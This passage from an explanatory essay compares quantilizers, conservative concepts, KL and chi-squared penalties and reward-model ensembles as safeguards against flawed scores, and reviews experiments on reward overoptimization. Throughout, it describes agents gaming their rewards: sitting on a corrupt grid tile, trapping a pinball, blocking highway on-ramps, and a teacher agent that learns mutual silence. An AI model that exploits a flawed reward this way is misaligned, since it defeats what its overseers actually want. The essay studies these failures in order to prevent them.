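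The designers can filter before quantilizing and still avoid the trap if they measure q against the original distribution γ. A fraction q of γ corresponds to a fraction q/γ(C) of the plans in C, which here is 1% divided by 5%, or 20%. The top 20% of C is 100 plans, the same 100 the robot would choose among if it ranked every plan outside C last.

Engineers could easily make this mistake without noticing. They might train a model on approved recipes only, call its output the base distribution, and quantilize at 1%. The usual bound still holds, but the new distribution has an expected hidden cost of 4, so the bound is 100 times that, or 400. They would need separate evidence that the approved recipes are safe, since evidence about how safe cooks are in general doesn't apply to the new distribution.

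Whether filtering first is worse than leaving the concept out depends on how common harmful plans are inside C. If C contains 2,000 plans and two are harmful, the harmful share is the same as under γ. The top 1% of C is 20 plans, and the worst case is 100, the same as with no concept. If C contains 5,000 plans and two are harmful, the top 1% is 50 plans and the worst case is 40.

If C admits 5,000 plans, the properly combined system still has a worst case of 20, because C contains the same two harmful plans. But the robot can choose the top 100 plans from 5,000 instead of from 500, so it can be much more selective about quality. The wider concept uses only 1 of the 6.6 bits of selection that a 1%-quantilizer allows. When a quantilizer is present, a concept should exclude harmful plans but few others, because making it as narrow as possible can waste most of those bits.

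The original C does poorly by this standard. With it, the robot chooses from the top fifth of the plans in C. A 20%-quantilizer with no concept chooses from the top fifth of all the plans, and its worst case is only 5, because at most ten of its 2,000 plans are harmful. C is hard to justify as a safety measure alone, but it would still be worth having if most of the plans it excludes made bad burritos, since the robot has to avoid those anyway.

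Taylor thought there might be ways to apply a measure of unnaturalness throughout an AI system and get guarantees about the whole, though she hadn't worked this out thoroughly. In the burrito post, she suggests limiting the unnaturalness of both the burritos and the process that generates the burrito distribution. The kitchen case supports measuring unnaturalness across the whole system, because every filter counts toward the same limit. Engineers who check each filter separately could approve a series of steps that is unsafe as a whole.

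### When one safeguard would be enough

The quantilizer is redundant if C contains nothing harmful, because a maximizer restricted to C would then do no hidden harm and would produce a better burrito than a quantilizer.

But inspection can't reliably show that C is free of harmful plans. If the designers check 100 of the 500 plans at random, they have a 64% chance of missing both harmful ones, even if they would recognize either at once. They could check all 500 here, but a realistic concept covers far more plans than anyone can read. A maximizer may choose any of them, so the designers need to know that none is harmful.

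A quantilizer needs only the weaker assurance that harm is rare, and random checks can provide it. If 3,000 plans drawn at random from γ are all harmless, the designers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is harmful. A 1%-quantilizer would then choose a harmful plan at most 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 300,000 checks, which is demanding but possible. For a maximizer, a random sample would have to include nearly every plan to give similar assurance.

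The concept is redundant if no harmful plan outside C can reach the top fraction q. In the kitchen example, this means all eight harmful plans outside C score too low to be among the best 100. The best 100 would then contain at most two harmful plans, and the quantilizer's worst case would be 20 with or without the concept.

This could happen. If the eight plans all involve a bitter poison and the score includes taste, they will score low, and the concept isn't needed to exclude them. But to rely on this, the designers would have to know that harms they haven't thought of also lower the score. The score leaves out hidden costs by definition, so a harmful plan that scores low does so partly by luck. A low score is also less likely when the harm comes from a shortcut that makes the burrito cheaper or quicker to make.

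The designers could instead try to show that γ contains no harmful plans outside C. That might be nearly true if γ comes from careful cooks. But the remaining risk would still matter if a single plan could do enormous damage, because the quantilizer can make that plan 100 times as likely. Both conditions therefore require knowledge that would have let the designers write a better score.

### Why a quantilizer still needs a goal

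A quantilizer also needs some goal concept. The base distribution can come from watching cooks, but the ranking has to reflect what the user wants, which requires a way to distinguish better burritos from worse ones, and burritos from soup.

Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) argues that if every action gets the same score, the agent should imitate the base distribution, since it has nothing to gain by departing from it and may have something to lose. Even with an informative score, imitation gives a better guarantee unless some fairly common actions are much better than average.

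In the kitchen example, imitation has an expected hidden cost of 1, while the 1%-quantilizer could have one as high as 100. Given that worst case, quantilizing is worthwhile only if it raises the expected score by more than 99. With C in place, the worst case falls to 20, so a gain of more than 19 is enough. The concept can make quantilizing worthwhile on tasks where imitation would otherwise be the better choice.

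The bound holds even if the goal concept isn't conservative, but a loose concept can ruin the result. Suppose γ describes everything a restaurant's staff do with tortillas, and 1% of the time they make wax burritos for the window. If the robot's concept is based on appearance, the wax burritos may score highest, since they never droop. A 1%-quantilizer would then make wax burritos every time. The bound doesn't help, because wax burritos are common under γ and were harmless when the staff made them, since nobody served them for lunch.

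One could instead build the goal into γ by including only what cooks do when a customer orders a burrito. A robot that imitates this distribution needs no separate concept of a burrito, which is close to the approach Christiano preferred. But if the robot then ranks those plans by the price of the ingredients, cheapest first, the top 1% might consist of orders where the cook forgot the filling. This mistake is harmless when it happens one time in 100, because the customer can send the burrito back, but a robot that makes it every time is useless. The more strongly a quantilizer selects, the more its ranking has to take into account what a burrito is.

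Taylor states the requirement more generally. A quantilizer treats its score as an estimate of the true objective that tends to be accurate on average over the base distribution. The estimate can be badly wrong about plans that people almost never follow, but it has to be reasonably accurate about the things they do every day, including making wax burritos.

### Conservative planning and the base distribution

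The two approaches come closest in conservative planning, where the AI prefers plans whose steps resemble familiar ones. In Arbital's example, an AI watches human players run around in a game engine and then has to design an agent that moves a box to the end of a room. The agent could fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground because the players stayed there.

A base distribution learned from the same players would have much the same effect. It would give flying almost no probability, so a quantilizer would rarely use it. According to Arbital, a sufficiently conservative AI would also keep using familiar options when many new kinds of plans become possible. A quantilizer would do the same unless someone retrained its base distribution on the new plans.

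Neither method needs a list of forbidden techniques. A commenter on Taylor's burrito post points out that "don't make any nanotech" is hard to specify without examples, and that nobody would think to forbid many similar techniques. An AI that keeps to how people normally cook avoids all of these.

Yudkowsky nevertheless kept the ideas separate. His longer list of open problems on Arbital has an entry for "typicality", which he describes as related to conservatism, and another for imitation that also gives the probability of the human taking each act. Those probabilities are nearly a base distribution, so his list included something like γ alongside conservative planning.

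Conservative planning and a base distribution γ over plans both favor typical means, while a conservative concept favors typical products, and this is the most important difference between them. If nanomachines assemble an ordinary burrito, the burrito fits the concept, but the plan is extremely improbable under γ. If a cook follows the usual recipe with beans from a contaminated delivery, the plan is ordinary but produces an abnormal burrito. A concept that covers the burrito's contents might exclude it, provided the robot can detect the contamination.

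Restricting only the product can even make the means stranger. The same commenter notes that an exact copy of a training burrito would obviously require nanotechnology, which is a very unusual way to make even the most typical burrito. So as designers narrow the concept toward exact copies, they have more reason to restrict the plan as well.

Conservative planning also restricts the means less firmly than a quantilizer does. Arbital describes a preference that applies when other things are equal, so a large enough advantage can outweigh it. Suppose a planner subtracts one point from a plan's score for every tenfold drop in how often cooks follow it. A plan they follow one time in ten loses one point, and a plan they follow one time in a million loses six. If the rarer plan scores more than five points higher before the penalty, the planner chooses it every time. A 1%-quantilizer would choose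 it at most one time in 10,000, whatever its score.

A preference for ordinary plans can be safer than quantilizing when the strange plan has no advantage. Suppose two equally good plans make up the top 1% of γ, an ordinary one with probability 0.9% and a strange one with probability 0.1%. The quantilizer follows the strange plan a tenth of the time, while a conservative planner always picks the ordinary one. To get both kinds of protection, designers could have a quantilizer ask the user before following any plan that is rare under γ, similar to Arbital's suggestion for unusual steps.

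Finally, conservative planning may check individual steps, while a base distribution can cover whole plans. An AI could buy every bag of beans in a city by repeating an ordinary step, buying one bag. A planner that checks each purchase separately may find nothing unusual. A base distribution over complete plans would give this plan almost no probability, since cooks don't buy all the beans in a city. But a quantilizer that decides on each purchase separately loses that advantage, for the same reason that repeated decisions weaken its bound.

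### Failures that get past both

Some harms get past both restrictions because people overlook them. For example, the pan that leaches lead can affect both the training burritos and the plans that make up γ.

Suppose the cooks use the pan 20% of the time and it makes crisper tortillas. If the score rewards crispness, the 1%-quantilizer may use the pan every time. The combined bound allows this, because 100 times 20% is far above 100%. The quantilizer protects strongly only against things that people rarely do.

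This violates Carey's assumption that good teachers show by example whatever they leave out of the score. The cooks don't know about the lead, so they don't convey the danger in the score or by example.

Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of adding the concept. If all ten harmful plans in the kitchen involve the same pan and C admits them all, the combined worst case is 100, the same as for the quantilizer alone. If harm is also unrelated to the score, the expected harm rises from 1 to 20, because the robot chooses among only 500 plans, including all ten harmful ones.

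Designers can reduce this overlap by using different sources. They could learn the concept from burritos that a food laboratory has tested and the base distribution from ordinary cooks. The lead would then get through only if both the laboratory and the cooks missed it. This takes more work than using the same cooks for both, and it doesn't help with a poison that neither the laboratory nor the cooks know about.

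The opposite problem arises with tasks that need something people have never done. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators initially took it for a mistake, according to Google DeepMind (2026). About 100 moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Fan Hui, a professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move.

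A 1%-quantilizer based on human play would make that move at most 1% of the time, even if the move had the highest score. A strategy that depended on three such moves would succeed at most one time in a million, if the quantilizer chose each separately and the moves were independent under γ. To play the single move with certainty, a quantilizer would need a q of 0.01%, and the bound would then allow 10,000 times the hidden cost of human play. A conservative concept of a good move, learned from human games, might exclude the move altogether.

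A Go program needs neither safeguard, because the rules define winning completely and the program can act only on the board. Designing a new medicine is harder, because the score will leave things out and the AI's actions affect the world. If the only effective drug is unlike every known one, a concept learned from known drugs excludes it. A quantilizer alone has at least a small chance of finding the drug, if γ gives any probability to the research plan that leads to it. With the concept added, the AI skips that plan unless it runs out of plans inside C or asks the user for an exception.

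For such tasks, Carey finds some consolation in the fact that imitation remains safe in theory even when quantilization has no guarantee. He mentions brain emulation, which would run a copy of a human mind on a computer, and factored cognition, which splits a hard problem into many small pieces of human-like reasoning. These could make an AI think much faster than a person, but essentially not better. They may be enough if the medicine needs 1,000 years of ordinary research, but probably not if it needs an idea that no researcher would have.

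Carey also lists conditions a task must meet for quantilization to be useful. Besides the assumption about teachers, doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be sufficient, the AI must not make enormous unseen benefits rarer, and the score must improve enough to justify using quantilization instead of imitation. Making a burrito plausibly meets these conditions. Carey considered it an open question whether any realistic task of great importance does, and expected the answer to come mainly from experiments.

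## Experiments on staying close to a base distribution

Early experiments on staying close to a base distribution used toy worlds, where researchers could add a flaw to the score and measure the damage it caused. Later experiments used language models, which come with their own base distribution. Developers often keep a model near that distribution, but with a weaker limit than a quantilizer's.

### A grid and three games

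In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues put agents on a grid of 25 tiles. Empty tiles give a reward of 0.1 per step, and one, two or four goal tiles give 0.9. A single corrupt tile displays a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. The quantilizer explores the whole grid, picks a random tile whose displayed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Its base distribution is therefore uniform over tiles and is not based on human behavior.

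They compared it with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They also tried a "softmax" version, which chooses at random but favors actions that seem better. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last row is the calculated average for an agent that picks at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

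| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Random pick (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer did roughly as well as expected from its definition. With one goal tile, it beat Q-learning, but at two of the three thresholds it did far worse than it should have. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the agent in the experiment apparently didn't quite match the definition.

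Softmax also chooses at random, but it did badly. Everitt and colleagues explain why with an example where one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks randomly among the actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks randomly between the two states ends up there half the time.

One tile in 25 is corrupt in this grid, so harm isn't rare. By the paper's calculation, the quantilizer would lose at most about 6% of the available reward if at most 0.1% of states were corrupt and high rewards were plentiful, but the experiment didn't test conditions close to these.

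Carey based the base distribution on people's behavior. He altered the scoring in three simulated games, gave the agents the altered scores, and judged them by how well they did what he actually wanted.

| Game | What the agent's score rewards | What Carey wanted | Human demonstrations | What the reward maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
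| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by the changed score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those games. He reports results for q at 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, with five training runs each. He also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the changed score.

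The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, the 1%-quantilizer also did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

This is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where Carey's theorem gives quantilizers a useful guarantee, because the unstated part of the reward is never positive there. Poor imitation may explain the result. The changed score rose as q fell in the other two games, as it should, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, so the networks probably didn't learn what made the best games good. The top 1% of games played is about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. These numbers are consistent with the amount of data explaining the difference, but three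 games are too few to confirm it.

There are also too few demonstrations to rule out rare harms. If none of the 380 pinball games contains a particular harm, we can be 95% confident only that people cause it in fewer than about 0.8% of games. A 1%-quantilizer could then cause it in up to 79% of games without violating Taylor's bound. For Hopper the figure is about 8%. Carey's study is therefore decent evidence that quantilizers avoid tricks that a maximizer always finds and people seldom use, but it provides no evidence about accidents too rare to appear in the recordings.

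### Best-of-n sampling

A pretrained language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and engineers can draw as many samples from it as their computing resources allow. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses and returns the one a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a second network, usually trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

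Best-of-n has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but it spreads its choices differently. If a fraction u of the base distribution scores higher than some response, and there are no ties, the density ratio for that response is

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)} = n(1-u)^{n-1}.$$

With n at 100, best-of-n makes the best response 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a response at the edge of the top 1% 37 times as likely, and one at the edge of the top 5% 0.6 times as likely. A 1%-quantilizer makes every response in the top 1% 100 times as likely and never picks one below it. Within the top 1%, best-of-n therefore favors the highest-scoring responses, where edge cases are most likely.

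The standard early experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who used models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, selected responses with a proxy, and watched what happened to the gold score. It rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain followed

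$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. The formula implies that the whole gain has disappeared once d² is four times its value at the peak. If quality were highest at about 32 samples, for example, it would be back where it started at 60,000.

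This decline is compatible with Taylor's bound, which allows the hidden cost to rise up to 60,000-fold at that point. The bound is far too loose to predict where quality peaks, so developers have to measure the peak or estimate it another way.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a recent 4-billion-parameter chat model. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In one set of runs, this formula explained 99% of the variation, though a plain logarithm fit almost as well.

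Their theory caps the average gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the cap by only about 37%. For a quantilizer, their advice would mean setting q to very roughly one over the number of relevant comparisons, since a smaller q mostly selects for the proxy's mistakes.

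That advice concerns average quality, and it could be much too permissive for rare disasters. Suppose the base model gives a disastrous response one time in 10 million and the reward model ranks it above all others. Best-of-8,192 would return it about once in 1,200 prompts, but a test the size of Aouad and colleagues' would have a 90% chance of never producing it. Even if it did appear, the gold model might also score it highly. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilization as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned, while increasing risk, until a failure that may be sudden. An experiment that tracks averages can detect the gradual decline that Gao and colleagues saw but miss that kind of failure.

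Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show mathematically why a reward model's average accuracy is weak reassurance. Let ε² be its average squared error on ordinary samples from the base model, and let C be the average density ratio of some better policy that designers hope to match. Whatever method they use, in the worst case they fall short of that policy by at least

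$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a reward model is wrong by one point on one response in a million, its ε² is only one in a million. But if C is also a million, the shortfall can still be a quarter of a point, on a scale that may only run from 0 to 1.

They also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method if the policy to be matched has a density ratio that is limited everywhere, as a quantilizer's is. Best-of-n gets worse when n is larger than that. On a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. Their own method limits the average density ratio instead of the number of samples, and its accuracy leveled off without falling.

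Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), give conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect score must eventually reduce quality. They propose tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak in quality, and report that this clearly beats ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation. One of their methods, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much likelier a response can become than under the base distribution, in this case by a factor of at most the average number of samples. But stopping at the peak of average quality may still be unsafe if the worst outcomes are too rare to affect the average.

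### What a KL penalty permits

Instead of drawing many samples for every prompt, developers can train the model itself to earn higher rewards. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio, measured in nats. A 1%-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. But an agent that stays within 4.6 nats can have an enormous density ratio for some actions, because the limit applies only to the average. For example, an agent could imitate γ 90% of the time and otherwise take an action that γ takes one time in a billion. Its KL divergence is only about 1.7 nats, although it takes that action 100 million times as often as γ does.

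Chi-squared (χ²) divergence lies between the two. It is the average of the density ratio itself, minus one, so very large ratios count for much more. The table sets each limit at the level a 1%-quantilizer can reach and gives the highest probability that an agent within that limit takes a harmful action.

| Probability of the action under γ | Every density ratio at most 100 | χ² at most 99 | KL at most 4.6 nats |
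|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

As the harm gets rarer under γ, the quantilizer's limit falls in proportion, while the KL limit barely changes. Taylor's bound therefore doesn't apply to models trained with a KL penalty. The two limits differ most for the rarest harms, which a quantilizer handles best.

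There is a partial exception. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy under a KL penalty is the base model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. With a penalty of strength β, that means

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\gamma(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no density ratio can exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. That is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and about 485 million when β is 0.05. So a fixed penalty on a bounded reward does imply a limit like a quantilizer's, provided that training actually finds the best policy, but the limit deteriorates very quickly as developers weaken the penalty.

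The penalty also brought little benefit in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It kept the model closer to the base model, but at any given distance the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so it had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

### When the score is occasionally very wrong

A KL penalty can fail completely when rewards are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but are no more useful than the base model.

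Larger errors can give an agent the same average gain with a smaller penalty, even when they are much rarer. Suppose errors above 1,000 points occur one time in a billion. An agent that produces one 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a penalty of about 0.15 nats. If errors above a million points occur one time in $10^{18}$, the agent needs to produce one in only 1 of every 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the penalty falls to about 0.0003 nats.

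A quantilizer with a fixed q can't do this, because its density ratios have a limit. But a small enough q causes a milder version of the same failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a much lighter tail, then raising the minimum score for keeping a response eventually yields responses of only average value, because the selection picks out only errors. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then true value keeps rising as the minimum score rises.

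It matters a great deal that the errors are independent of quality. In one example, the score is exact for very good and very bad responses and noisy for middling ones. The score is right on average at every level of quality, and the errors have light tails, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses whose scores happened to be raised by noise.

They then checked some open reward models. The scores that one model gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores but found none worth exploiting. An agent that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base distribution.

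This is mildly reassuring about ordinary responses. However, 16,000 samples provide little evidence about responses rarer than one in several thousand, and there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. The finding is also puzzling, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, and that responses a reward model overrates tend to be bad in other ways. This seems plausible, and the same worry about edge cases motivated quantilizers.

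### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a χ² penalty in place of KL. They call a score a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the things the base policy does. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

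The theorem applies to a quantilizer making a single decision, because the quantilizer's χ² is at most 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with the true objective. A 10%-quantilizer gains about 1.76 standard deviations on the proxy, and the theorem subtracts 1.31 for its distance from γ, so its true gain is at least 0.5. A 1%-quantilizer gains 2.67, but the theorem subtracts 4.34 and so no longer guarantees any improvement. Designers can therefore choose q using the correlation between the proxy and what they want, which they might be able to estimate. Unlike Taylor's bound, the theorem allows hidden benefits as well as hidden costs.

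Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five simulated tasks with flawed scores. They tried two versions of each penalty, one applied to the agent's choice of action in each situation and the other to how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chat model | Tomato-watering grid |
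|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| KL on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| χ² on actions | −1.3 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.3 | −11.7 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.9 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.2 |

Maximizing without a penalty was disastrous in every task. The choice between KL and χ² mattered less than one might expect from the theory, and in most tasks what the penalty covered mattered more. In the glucose task, an agent that repeatedly gives slightly too little insulin looks almost normal at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. This is a practical example of the problem that repeated decisions cause for quantilizers.

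These experiments do involve harms that are rare under the base policy. The unrestricted traffic agent raised the average speed by blocking highway on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely and the others waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on the ramps, and agents that stayed near human driving didn't cause the problem. But an agent could discover and repeat this harm during training. The results are much weaker evidence about a single irreversible accident, which might not occur in any of the five runs. The table also shows each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which designers of a real system wouldn't know. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

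### When the base model is only an imitation

All these limits measure distance from a model that only approximates the people whose behavior designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can exploit the difference between the model and the people. In an unfamiliar situation, a model that imitates people carefully can't rule much out, so it has to give some probability to things people would never do, particularly things that are simple to describe. An agent seeking reward can choose those things.

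The proof is for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favors simple ones. Once something unprecedented happens, the agent can switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The KL divergence added by switching depends on how simple the event and the score are, not on how safe the imitated people were. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

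A quantilizer based on the same imitator would have the same problem. The proof shows that the imitator assigns a certain share of its probability to the reward-seeking policy. If q is no larger than that share, a quantilizer over complete plans can follow such a policy every time. It still satisfies Taylor's bound relative to the imitator, but the bound no longer limits how far its behavior departs from that of people.

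Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. A language model, Mixtral, played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the base policy was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation, which is stricter than the usual penalty on divergence.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half marks, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the agent had to establish the pattern. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added little. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

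Ten nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but much further from human behavior. They didn't measure how often real teachers respond this way, and the harm was trivial. Still, the experiment tests an assumption behind the best-of-n studies, that the base model's rare behavior resembles anything people do.

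Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If one of the hypotheses it keeps is true, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. A quantilizer built on it would then keep Taylor's bound relative to people's actual behavior.

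Pairing the imitator with a quantilizer comes close to combining the two proposals from 2016. The imitator identifies trusted behavior much as a unanimous learner identifies burritos, and the quantilizer limits the search within that behavior. As with conservative concepts, the drawback is that an imitator with too many hypotheses may refuse to do almost anything. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time, but they had no practical version of it to test.

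## Experiments on cautious scoring, alone and with a base distribution

Researchers have seldom tested conservative concepts under that name. The closest experiments are on classifiers and reward models, which also have to evaluate inputs unlike their training examples. Some of these experiments make scoring more cautious by giving a high score only if several models agree or if an answer resembles the training examples.

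Image classifiers provided an early reason for caution. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a neural network would label with as much confidence as possible. They either evolved the pictures or repeatedly adjusted them to raise the network's confidence. The search produced images that people can't recognize but that networks labelled with up to 99.99% confidence. In one case, a network labelled white noise as a lion. These networks were among the best of their time at classifying ordinary pictures. They had learned to separate lions from other things in photographs, but the concept they learned also included some white noise.

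The reward models that score language models' answers still have a similar weakness. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer hard reasoning problems and used a reward model to choose among the answers. The chosen answer was right 17.3% of the time with the best number of samples, but only 1.7% of the time with 512 samples.

### Using the lowest of several scores

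A unanimous learner accepts a burrito only if every hypothesis that fits its data accepts it. The nearest equivalent for reward models is to train several of them and use the lowest score. A milder rule is to subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models from their average score. The table applies these rules to three burritos, using invented scores from five models.

| Burrito | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
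|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Full of toxic preservative | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Cooked in the pan that leaches lead | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Given only the first two burritos, the average rule picks the one with the preservative, while both cautious rules pick the ordinary one because one model's low score for the preservative is enough to prevent the mistake. If the third burrito is available, all three rules choose it because none of the models accounts for the lead.

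Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their setup was like that of Gao and colleagues, where a large reward model stands in for human judgment. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, mostly with 44 million parameters each. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

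The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Quality never declined with either cautious rule. Averaging also prevented a decline when labels were clean, but with noisy labels quality eventually fell. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a typical single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Ensembles of four or five models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

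This is only a loose test of conservative concepts. The five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, differing only in random details of training, so they were a small and probably rather uniform sample of the hypotheses that fit the data. The system also looked for the answer with the highest cautious score, whereas a conservative concept only has to decide which answers are acceptable.

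### Caution together with a KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling already limits how far the system can move from its base distribution. To test caution without that limit, Coste and colleagues also trained the language model to earn higher scores, with and without a KL penalty.

| Scoring | No KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | Quality rises and then falls | A penalty of 0.2 prevents the decline, but at a significant cost in quality |
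| Either cautious rule | Quality declines less | A penalty of 0.01 prevents the decline, with no notable loss |

This experiment compares the two kinds of safeguard more directly than the others here. Caution alone was not enough, and the penalty alone was enough only when it was strong. When combined with caution, a penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough. This fits the combined bound, where a concept removes some of the harmful options and a limit on selection keeps the system from amplifying the rest.

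Disagreement among the reward models helps explain the result. With noisy labels, this disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the reward models' average score, but only about 20% when the score included a penalty for disagreement. Training on the average apparently moved the language model toward answers that some of the reward models overrated.

The weaker penalty gives much less protection against rare harms, though. If scores ran from 0 to 1, the best policy under a penalty of 0.2 would have every density ratio below about 150. With a penalty of 0.01, the limit would be more than $10^{43}$. The experiment shows that caution can replace a strong penalty in preserving average quality, but not in preventing rare disasters.

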